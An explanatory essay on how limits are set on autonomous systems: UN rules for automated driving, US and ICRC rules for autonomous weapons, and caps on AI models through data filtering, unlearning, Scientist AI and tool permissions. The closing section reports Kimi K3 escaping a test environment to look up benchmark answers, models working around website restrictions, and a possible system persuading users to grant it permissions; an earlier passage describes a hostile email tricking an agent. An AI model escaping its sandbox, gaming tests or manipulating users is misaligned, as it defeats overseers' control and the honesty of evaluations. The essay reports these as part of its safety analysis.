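A machine can check these limits. Macau Business' *UN adopts 1st int'l regulation for level 3 automation in heavy vehicles* reports that such systems will not operate unless all the required conditions are met. A driver who tries to use one on a country lane should find that it does not switch on.

The 60 km/h speed limit made the driving task much easier. Braking firmly at 6 metres per second squared, a car needs about 23 m to stop from 60 km/h and about 109 m from 130 km/h, before allowing for any delay in reacting. At the higher speed, its sensors therefore have to recognise an obstacle from several times as far away. A collision at 130 km/h also involves 4.7 times as much energy as one at 60 km/h.

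Germany proposed raising the speed cap to 130 km/h in September 2020, three months after the vote and four months before the regulation took effect, according to the minutes of a UN working party included in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*. Eleven other participants, including China, France, the United Kingdom and the European Commission, were "rather supportive". The World Forum adopted the increase in June 2022, and it applied from January 2023 in countries that chose to adopt it.

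Regulators seem to have relied more on new requirements than on a record of safe driving at 60 km/h when they raised the speed cap. The Robot Report describes the increase as building on the experience countries had gained since 2020, but that experience was limited. Germany approved the best-known system, Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, only at the end of 2021, about six months before the vote, and Germany's proposal predated the regulation's entry into force.

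According to GlobalAutoRegs, the amendment added rules for changing lanes, responding to emergency vehicles, collecting data and the minimal-risk manoeuvre, which is what the car does if the driver fails to take over. The higher speed makes these rules necessary. In a traffic jam, a car whose driver fails to take over can stop in its lane, but on a fast-moving motorway a stationary car is a hazard, so it helps if the system can reach the hard shoulder. The restrictions on road type stayed in place, according to Future Transport-News' *UN regulation increases automated driving speed limit to 130km/h*.

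Lane changes created a risk to motorcycles that automated cars had not posed when they stayed in their lane at 60 km/h. In *United Nations will allow automated cars to manoeuvre at higher speeds* (2022), FEMA, the European motorcyclists' federation, argued that the safety of motorcycles must be the highest priority when automated cars change lanes at speed.

### What carmakers did with the higher limit

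Carmakers made little use of it. Mercedes had German approval to run Drive Pilot at 95 km/h by early 2025, still well short of 130, and then dropped the product. The Chinese news report *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (凤凰网, 2026) notes that neither the new S-Class, launched in January 2026, nor the updated EQS offers it. Mercedes' technology chief, Jörg Burzer, conceded that it had been of limited use and said that being first with a technology does not mean meeting customers' needs.

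The report describes a system that worked only in congested motorway traffic, in daylight and good weather, on roads with a detailed digital map, and at up to 64 km/h (40 mph), which is probably the limit for the American version. Buyers in Germany paid €5,000 to €9,000 for it, and American drivers paid $2,500 a year. An American driver who could use it for one hour a week would have paid about $48 per hour.

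Other companies have also retreated from Level 3. BMW does not offer it on the updated 7 Series, citing weak demand, although *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reports that development continues. Stellantis announced in February 2025 that its system was ready, but never put it on sale. *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (凤凰网, 2026) attributes that decision to cost, technical difficulty and uncertain demand. It also cites the data firm Mobility Global, which identifies Level 3's main problems as a limited operating range, high cost and infrequent use.

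By the end, the UN's speed ceiling was not holding these systems back. Raising a legal limit lets a manufacturer attempt more, but the manufacturer still has to prove that the car can do it and pay for crashes if it cannot. Mercedes accepted responsibility for accidents while Drive Pilot was in control, which gave the company a strong reason to restrict the conditions in which the system could be used.

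Carmakers are now focusing on advanced Level 2 systems. Mercedes' replacement, MB.Drive Assist Pro, can drive an entire journey, including city junctions, traffic lights and motorways, but the driver has to watch the road and remains responsible. In effect, Mercedes has swapped a system with high autonomy and a very narrow domain for one with less autonomy and a much wider domain. Customers seem to prefer this, and it exposes the manufacturer to less legal risk.

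It is less clear that the exchange improves safety. Regulation 157 kept the old system away from cyclists, pedestrians and oncoming traffic. The new one meets all three, and its main protection is a driver who may have little to do for long stretches. People in that position are poor at taking back control. UN rules are moving in the same direction as the market. In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed wider powers for driver-supervised systems. The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, called the technology risky in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026).

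Driverless cars avoid the problem of inattentive drivers because they do not rely on a driver. In June 2026 the World Forum adopted the first global regulation for fully automated driving. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) describes it as a set of common safety requirements with a shared method of validation. Mercedes plans to skip Level 3 and is testing Level 4 robotaxis in Abu Dhabi, but Burzer does not expect Level 4 cars to enter production until after 2030. Robotaxis may suit a narrow domain better than private cars do. An operator can keep its fleet busy all day in one well-mapped part of a city and spread the cost of proving the cars safe over those hours. The owner of a Drive Pilot car could use the system only in traffic jams in good weather.

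## Limits on the decision to use force: weapons

The usual cap on autonomous weapons lets the machine find, track and hit a target but requires a person to make some part of the decision to use force. With many weapons, that person, like a driver supervising an automated car, may have little to do for an hour and then a second or two to decide whether the machine should attack. Militaries could do without the person if they chose. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that the Israeli Harpy drone has been able to detect and destroy enemy radars by itself since the early 1990s.

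### Approval and veto

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it cannot attack until a person approves the target, and operator-supervised autonomous if it attacks unless a person stops it. The policy defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention, whether or not anyone is watching.

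| | Approval | Veto | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's term | Semi-autonomous | Operator-supervised autonomous | Autonomous |
| Who selects the target | A person | The machine | The machine |
| What happens if the person does nothing | No attack | The attack goes ahead | The attack goes ahead |

The choice between a veto, where the weapon attacks unless the operator objects, and an approval rule, where it attacks only if the operator agrees, matters most when the operator is busy, confused or cut off. Suppose an operator has time to examine 60% of the targets a machine proposes, and recognises 80% of its mistakes on those. A veto would stop 48% of the mistaken attacks (0.6 × 0.8). An approval rule would stop 88% (48% + 40%), because the weapon would also hold fire on the 40% of targets that nobody had examined. It would hold fire on 40% of the genuine targets too. If the operator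 approved the remaining targets without examining them, the approval rule would stop no more mistakes than a veto.

The same weapon can often operate with or without a human deciding on each target. The Altius drones made by Anduril, an American defence company, can carry out a whole mission by themselves, but the company has marketed them with an operator "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene. According to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, cited by Just Security, in practice the operator still makes the final decision on each target. This is an enforced cap that depends on system design and standing procedure, and a military could allow more autonomy without replacing the drone.

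Approval is also less strict than it sounds. Under the US policy, an operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class, such as any tank of a certain model. Just Security describes a drone swarm sent to attack a tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one, and if they do, the original approval covers much less of the attack.

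### What the US directive requires

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Its central rule requires designers to build these weapons so that the people in charge of them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when force is used. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the policy neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop". Michael Horowitz, then the official in charge of the policy, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

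Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that neither version makes clear what level of judgment is appropriate or who decides. The vagueness is deliberate. Just Security recounts that the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the right level depends on the circumstances in which the weapon operates. This is reasonable for weapons as different as a torpedo and a missile interceptor, but it gives inspectors nothing to measure.

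The directive also gives no figures for its limits on time and area. A weapon must complete its attacks within a timeframe and geographic area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If it can't, it must break off or get more input from an operator before it continues. Because the commander decides the figures, the cap could be as tight as letting a drone search 5 km² for ten minutes, or so loose that the drone could search a whole province for a day.

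The more concrete part is the review. Before an autonomous weapon enters formal development, three senior officials have to approve it: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Three must approve it again before it reaches the field, with the under secretary for acquisition in place of the one for research. They check, among other things, that:

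- operators can understand the weapon's status and know how to switch it off
- tests have covered realistic conditions, including an enemy who tries to deceive it
- engineers can reprogram it quickly if it does something unintended

If the weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment later change substantially, it needs a new review.

Semi-autonomous weapons do not have to go through this process. Neither do operator-supervised weapons that defend a base, ship or vehicle against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target objects rather than people. The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The public cannot tell how strict the review is, because officials have repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons have gone through it, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update,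 DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

The president and Congress both took up the directive in 2026. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. It isn't clear whether the Pentagon met that deadline, so the 2023 version is still the best guide to the rules.

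In the same month, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the human judgment rule and the review into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would also require a means to intervene or terminate, a fail-safe that allows manual control, and records of how the weapon selected its targets. An inspector could check for these features. The draft's one absolute limit is that neither AI nor autonomy may decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. For everything else, it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It makes a Pentagon testing office responsible for checking the weapons, though the department had proposed to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

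### The Red Cross proposals

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants limits that don't depend on a commander's intentions. It is concerned that an autonomous weapon attacks whatever matches a general "target profile", so the person who launches it does not choose, or even know, exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

The ICRC (2026) restates its proposal that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand or predict, and those designed or used to target people directly. All other autonomous weapons would face limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of their use, and could not be used where civilians or civilian objects are present. People would also have to supervise these weapons effectively and be able to intervene and deactivate them in time.

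Most of these limits work without anyone having to react quickly. Suppose a weapon cannot tell some civilian lorries from military ones, and one of these civilian lorries enters every 10 km² of the area each hour. A weapon that searches 50 km² for four hours would meet about 20 of them, while one that searches 5 km² for half an hour would meet an expected 0.25. The software is no better at recognising lorries, but it has one-eightieth as many chances to misidentify one. A limit on scale then restricts the damage, because a weapon that can strike only once cannot make the same error on a second target.

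The ICRC lists the quantities to limit but gives no figures. A universal figure would be hard to choose because an area of the same size could be empty desert in one war and a suburb in another.

### Mines that stop working

A landmine is a very simple autonomous weapon. Its target profile is anything heavy enough to press the fuse, and it explodes without human approval. Amended Protocol II sets exact figures for some mines. The protocol is a 1996 addition to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which governments also discuss autonomous weapons.

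The figures apply to anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. If 1,000 out of 10,000 mines fail to destroy themselves, the backup must therefore deactivate at least 990 of them, or 99%.

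Self-destruction is an enforced cap, because it depends on a device to detonate the mine on time. Self-deactivation happens when a component the mine needs, typically a battery, runs out irreversibly. It is close to an intrinsic cap, since a mine with a flat battery cannot fire its fuse. The mine still contains explosive, though, so clearance teams have to treat it as dangerous.

The rule on mines gives a quantity, a limit and a date, so a laboratory can test a batch of mines against it. The US directive lacks this kind of specification. The rule can be this specific because it limits only how long a mine works, which does not require a definition of good judgment.

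The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 sets a stricter rule, prohibiting all anti-personnel mines, including those that destroy themselves. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left it in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026, all citing the threat from Russia. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty has no procedure for that. The five countries that left remain bound by Amended Protocol II.

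The protocol restricts these countries less than it seems to, so their example is weak evidence that an exact cap lasts longer than a ban. Mines that soldiers lay by hand do not have to meet the 30-day and 120-day figures if they are inside a fenced, marked and guarded area, which is how a country would probably fortify a border in peacetime. The limits will be harder to keep if one of these armies wants to scatter mines in front of an advancing enemy.

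### The Patriot deaths of 2003

The most common objection to capping autonomy in weapons is that a human operator adds little. An operator with seconds to decide, little practice and a screen showing only the computer's conclusions will usually agree with the computer. The standard examples are two accidents in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Patriot is an American air-defence system that can fire at missiles and aircraft automatically or on an operator's command. On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew. The computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the aircraft did not answer the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and launched. Their training had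 focused on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms.

On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the computer had identified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. According to *Army of None* (2018) by Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the first version of Directive 3000.09, an officer ordered the launchers made ready. The system was in automatic mode, so the computer fired once the launchers were ready.

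According to these accounts, a crew made the decision in the first case, and nobody stopped the machine in time in the second. Human approval did not prevent the loss of the Tornado because the people giving it had almost no information except the classification they were supposed to check.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found in its own review, summarized in January 2005, that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the army trained operators to trust the software. That approach made sense for a heavy missile attack, but in this war Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriot also engaged two friendly aircraft, which is a tiny error rate per sortie. But because nearly everything in the sky was friendly, those two aircraft made up almost one in five of Patriot's 11 targets.

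The board also criticised the system meant to identify friendly aircraft and the poor information sharing between units, and it recommended giving operators more oversight and control of the Patriot's main actions. Training and staffing improved more slowly than the equipment. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the accidents for the US Army, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that crews still trained mainly on routine drills and that the army moved people on before they could develop real expertise.

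Patriot also exposes a gap in the directive. Supervised systems that defend bases against missiles are exempt from the senior review, so a new weapon built to do Patriot's job could probably skip that review too.

### What a person with seconds to decide can add

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained most of this problem 20 years before the accidents, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a task because they think people are unreliable, then leave operators the parts the designers could not automate, which are often the hardest. Skills fade without use, so an operator who rarely takes control does it badly. People are also poor at watching for rare events, and even motivated observers lose concentration after about half an hour.

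Her argument about speed applies most directly to weapons. If a computer makes a decision because it can weigh more information faster than its operator, the operator can't check that decision in real time and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. A Patriot crew could see a track labelled as a missile, but had no time to repeat the analysis behind the label.

Later experiments support her. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave volunteers a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to flag. They also followed its wrong advice when other instruments, which they knew to be accurate, contradicted it. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed such research and found that experts as well as beginners relied too much on automation, particularly when they had several things to do at once, and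 that simple practice did not prevent this.

Over-reliance on AI varies with how much people know about it. In a study published in 2024, Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries and gave them an aircraft-identification task. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Over-reliance was strongest among people with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. This suggests that deeper training helps where drills do not, although the survey task did not reproduce the stress of an air-defence post.

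One reply to the objection is to slow the machine down. *Operationalising human control*, an article on the military education site Grounded Curiosity, argues that autonomous weapons may need to work at human speed, and that users must understand both the weapon and the place where they are using it. It also argues that decisions made during planning cannot substitute for control at the moment of use. Slowing the weapon down works for an attack on a parked convoy, where a five-minute delay may make little difference, but not for defence against a missile that will arrive in one minute.

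For those cases, it seems better to set the cap in advance, so that nobody has to react in the moment. Commanders can choose a weapon's area, duration and number of shots hours beforehand, with advice and time to reconsider. But the Patriot accidents show that the kind of limit matters. A rule that Patriot may fire automatically only at ballistic missiles would not have protected White, because it would have relied on the same computer that had misclassified his aircraft as one. OpenAPS's protections have a similar weakness, since they run on the computer they are meant to check. Keeping the launchers on standby until an attack is under way, or closing a corridor of airspace to automatic fire, doesn't depend on the classification. However, either limit could keep Patriot from stopping a real missile that arrives before the limit is lifted.

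The objection therefore holds against one form of cap, rushed approval or veto by a poorly trained operator. It is much weaker against approval with time to think and against limits on place, time and scale. Removing the person would not necessarily be safer, either. In 2003 the machine made the initial mistakes, and both aircraft would presumably still have been shot down without an operator.

### Jamming and the final approach

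A person can approve or veto an attack only while their link to the weapon works. In Ukraine, each side jams the other's drones, and the link tends to fail just before the drone reaches its target.

A jammer on the target interferes more with a drone's radio link as the drone approaches, mostly because of the distances involved. In open air, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. Suppose a pilot is 10 km from a tank that carries a jammer of the same power as the pilot's transmitter. Halfway there, the drone receives both signals at equal strength. At 500 m from the tank, it is 9.5 km from the pilot, 19 times as far, so the jammer's signal is about 360 times stronger (19²). Hills and buildings make this worse, because a drone that dives towards the ground often loses its line of sight to the pilot.

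Engineers responded by letting drones finish the attack alone. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and onboard software recognises it and steers towards it if the signal is lost. Just Security describes a similar system in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025. Operators selected the final target groups, but the drones could adjust their flight after losing contact, identify and prioritise targets with onboard vision, and detonate by themselves. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, estimated in 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. At those rates, an army that refused the technology would need several times as many drones to hit the same number of targets.

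Under the US directive, a drone that homes in on a target its operator has selected is still semi-autonomous, so letting software steer the final approach does not break the approval rule. However, the operator cannot call off the attack once the link is lost, even after seeing a civilian walk up to the target. This loss of control is small when the final approach lasts a few seconds, but it grows with the distance at which the software takes over.

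A longer gap also makes it more tempting to let the drone choose its target. Ukrainian intelligence describes the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025, as an autonomous drone that works where jamming blocks radio control. It can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator.

Both armies have also tried to preserve the link. Many of their drones now trail a thin optical fibre that radio jammers can't affect, so the pilot keeps control until impact. An army can therefore keep human control despite jamming, but the spool adds weight and limits range, and the fibre can snag.

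### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the cases so far, the military decides how much autonomy to allow. In February 2026 a supplier, Anthropic, tried to set its own limits. The Pentagon was already using its AI model Claude and wanted to be able to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would not agree to its use in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that current AI models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person.

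When Anthropic refused to give way, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under a different law.

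Anthropic's condition was an access restriction rather than a capability cap, because it limited only what one customer was allowed to do with Claude. The customer could also avoid the restriction by buying from another supplier.

The June memorandum went further by requiring agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against this policy. Waivers can last no longer than a year.

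A reasonable argument for this is that soldiers who rely on a system need to know its maker can't switch it off during an operation, and that elected governments have a better claim than companies to decide how an army fights. The memorandum also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. But if a supplier insists on a limit because it believes its product will fail in a certain use, the government may now treat that as grounds to end the contract. The decision to cap the system then rests entirely with the government, the party that most wants the capability.

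### Pressure in Washington, talks at the United Nations

In its memorandum, the White House accuses earlier administrations of "undue bureaucracy" and argues that rivals are fielding autonomous systems with little regard for human oversight. In a letter the same month, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was long enough to analyse the risks a new directive posed to American troops. He asked how the directive would prevent friendly fire, and warned that adversaries might provoke accidents involving hastily fielded weapons so that allies would restrict US bases or overflights.

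In September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon wants to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command working by 1 October. According to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation. The plan creates a large organisation whose success will depend on how quickly it fields unmanned weapons, although a new command does not by itself loosen the rules on human judgment.

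International law has not set a firmer limit. Governments took up autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in 2013, and a group of government experts later began regular meetings. In 2023 the United Nations set the goal of a binding treaty by 2026. Just Security judged in mid-2023 that the talks had made modest progress but had not met their core goals, largely because governments still disagreed about what an autonomous weapon is. The negotiators of the mine protocol had an easier task because everyone could agree on what a mine was and how to measure the 30-day limit.

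## Limits on what an AI model knows and may do

Developers don't choose a large language model's abilities as directly as designers choose a robot's motors or the battery that ends a mine's working life. They train the model on an enormous amount of text, and what it learns is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A developer who wants a model without a certain ability has to keep the model from learning it, suppress it afterwards, or restrict what the model can do with it.

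The choice depends largely on who will hold the weights. The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, keeps the weights on its own servers and can screen requests or cut off a customer at any time. Once an open-weight model is released, anyone can download it, run it unsupervised and train it further. The developer cannot recall the weights, so only a cap built into them can still work.

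### Filtering the training data

The most direct way to reduce a model's generality is to leave a subject out of its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with biology that could help someone build a weapon. Their filter works in two steps:

1. A program searches every training document for terms from a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. Any document with fewer than two of these terms stays in. This clears more than 90% of the data very cheaply.
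2. A small classifier, trained on examples of worrying and ordinary biology, scores the remaining documents. Those above a set threshold are left out.

The filter used less than 1% as much computation as training the model. The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the blocklist caught, about 8 to 9% of the data.

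Measuring what a model doesn't know proved difficult. The standard test uses multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on it, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers found no loss of ability outside biology.

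More importantly, the researchers tested whether someone could restore the missing knowledge. They trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the excluded material, over roughly 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards for open-weight models typically fail within a few hundred steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the best alternatives.

That is a large improvement from a low starting point. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would probably cost around $100 to rent, so computing power is hardly an obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues think that getting good data might be one. The researchers already had the benchmark and its accompanying documents, which cost over $200,000 to produce, but an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on a comparable collection.

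### Unlearning

Filtering has to happen before training, which for a large model is very expensive to repeat. Unlearning tries to remove an ability from a finished model. One of the best-performing methods, circuit breaking, needs a set of harmful texts and a set of harmless ones. Let *h*(*x*) stand for the model's original internal activity when it reads a text *x*, and *h*′(*x*) for its activity after the change. Further training pursues two aims at once:

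- For harmless texts, it keeps the distance between *h*′(*x*) and *h*(*x*) as small as possible, so that the model behaves as before.
- For harmful texts, it pushes *h*′(*x*) towards a right angle to *h*(*x*), so that the new activity has nothing in common with the old and the model can't make use of what it knows.

In ordinary use, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found circuit breaking slightly better on the multiple-choice questions and filtering slightly better on the harder version. When they trained the models further, even harmless Wikipedia articles soon undid circuit breaking but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the subject. An attacker therefore needs no special data to remove circuit breaking, and a company might remove it by accident when adapting a model to its own documents.

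This is probably because unlearning leaves most of the knowledge in the weights and only blocks access to it. If so, unlearning is an enforced cap, even though the block and the knowledge are stored in the same file. Filtering is close to an intrinsic cap, although an owner can still add the knowledge through training.

A model trained on data with a subject filtered out can still use a textbook on that subject if someone supplies it or the model finds it with a search tool. Researchers wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models a passage containing each answer, and the filtered models did well. Circuit breaking was better at preventing this because it disrupts the model's processing of such text wherever the text comes from. Combining the two methods protected against more kinds of attack than either alone, but none of the defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model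 and supplied the passage.

Filtering also seems to work better for removing facts than for changing behaviour. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models sometimes became easier to prompt into toxic output. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge can be filtered out because it comes from a small number of documents, whereas rudeness needs no special knowledge. Their models were small and weaker than others of their size, so the study doesn't show how well filtering works on a model that can infer the missing facts.

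### A capped model that kept improving

In October 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI tried to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it planned to publish. The model has roughly 3 trillion parameters, over 400 times as many as the models in the biology study. Moonshot announced the curbs amid growing fear that autonomous AI could make hacking much more effective, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).

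*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training went on. It traced this to security-related text in the general training data and to security exercises in the later stage, where the model learns by trial and error. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

To measure the effect, it also trained a version without the cuts. Both versions took a test based on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and it had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores, all from Moonshot's own testing:

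| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But without them the score would have risen by 57.2 points from one model to the next, and they reduced that gain by only 9.5 points, about a sixth. K3 was already drawing scrutiny in August and its successor came out in October, so a sixth of the improvement probably amounts to a few weeks of progress.

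There are two plausible reasons why filtering achieved less here than in the biology study. First, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training, so the model started with whatever K3 already knew about security. Second, writing an exploit draws on the same skills as finding and fixing a bug. Developers can leave out papers on dangerous viruses without making a model worse at chemistry or history, but they can't sell a good coding model that doesn't understand how programs fail.

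Outside tests also show how much the model had improved. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 was still well behind the leading American systems at exploiting software flaws. In December, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that the new model had matched the one Anthropic released in June. The comparison used three simulated computer networks, and neither model completed the hardest. AISI called Kimi the first open-weight model to reach this level.

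Maier reports that Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid advancing what AI can do in cyberattacks. It had not promised a low level of hacking ability. Moonshot pointed out that K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and AISI's result is consistent with that. The released model scored below DeepSeek's on Moonshot's test, whereas the version without the cuts would have scored above it. So the cuts may have kept Moonshot from giving attackers a model better at hacking than those they could already download.

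A limit defined by what competitors have released rises whenever they release something better, whereas a robot's force limit stays the same when a rival builds a stronger arm. Moonshot could have set a much firmer cap by fixing a score, such as K3's 33.3%, and continuing to remove material until the new model met it. But that would probably have considerably reduced the new model's programming ability, which was one of its main selling points.

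Moonshot deserves some credit for publishing the comparison. Developers rarely train and test an uncapped version alongside the one they release, and without one nobody could tell how little the cuts had changed.

### AI that answers but does not act

A different approach limits a model's autonomy rather than its knowledge. Its most ambitious version is Scientist AI, which the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and several co-authors proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They argue that an AI becomes dangerous when it combines intelligence with goals of its own and the means to pursue them, so they would build Scientist AI with only the intelligence.

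Scientist AI has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the available data and gives each one a probability. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose someone asks an AI model whether a certain command will destroy a company's records. One theory of how the company's system works has a 70% probability of being right, and under it the chance of destroying the records is 1%. Another has a 30% probability, and under it the chance is 50%. The overall chance is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.5, or about 16%. A model that relied only on the likelier theory would report 1% and might encourage a serious mistake.

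The design also treats what people write as evidence to explain. If the data contain a claim that a drug is safe, the system looks for reasons someone might have made it, including that the drug is safe. The paper contrasts this with today's chatbots, which learn to imitate and please people and may pick up human goals in the process.

If the design works, the cap on autonomy is intrinsic, because the system has no goals and can only estimate probabilities. However, the cap is easy to undo from outside. A short program could query the system for the action most likely to make money, carry out that action, report the result and repeat. This loop would be an agent whose intelligence comes from the question-answering system. Like the missing bolus command in the original OpenAPS software, the cap therefore limits only the component, not everything that people might build around it.

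Scientist AI also faces a commercial objection. An agent can run an experiment, see that it failed and try another, while a system that only answers questions has to wait for a person. Customers who want finished work will tend to prefer the agent. Bengio and his co-authors partly accept this, since they propose using Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents, among other uses. It would estimate the chance that an agent's next action causes harm and block the action if the chance is too high. In that role it enforces a cap on another system, and the protection depends on how accurate its estimates are. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea.

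### Limits on tools and permissions

Most developers build agents, so in practice they limit autonomy by controlling what an agent can access. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, recommend this partly because nobody yet understands well which of a model's abilities or tendencies would lead to a loss of control. They focus on three things outside the model: the setting in which people use the system, its affordances (the tools and resources available to it), and its permissions (what it may do with them).

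An agent that sorts a manager's email has an affordance, a connection to the mailbox, that would let it read, send and delete messages. Sorting requires it only to read messages and attach labels, so those should be its only permissions. This is the principle of least privilege, which computer security has followed for decades. If a hostile message tricks the agent into trying to forward confidential files, the mail server blocks the attempt, so the protection doesn't depend on the agent recognising the trick.

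Stix and colleagues advise developers to ask first whether the task needs a tool, then to list everything the tool would make possible, including harmful uses, and then to restrict it through permissions. Machine safety follows a similar order, in which designers remove a hazard before they add a guard. Removing the network connection from an agent's computer prevents the agent from sending anything, while a rule against using the connection is only as reliable as the software that enforces it.

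More capable models are harder for that software to restrain. Constantin mentions that Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its models had worked around restrictions on real websites, and it then suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations. Stix and colleagues warn that a future system might also persuade a poorly informed user to grant it more tools or permissions. No permission system can prevent that if the user is entitled to grant them.

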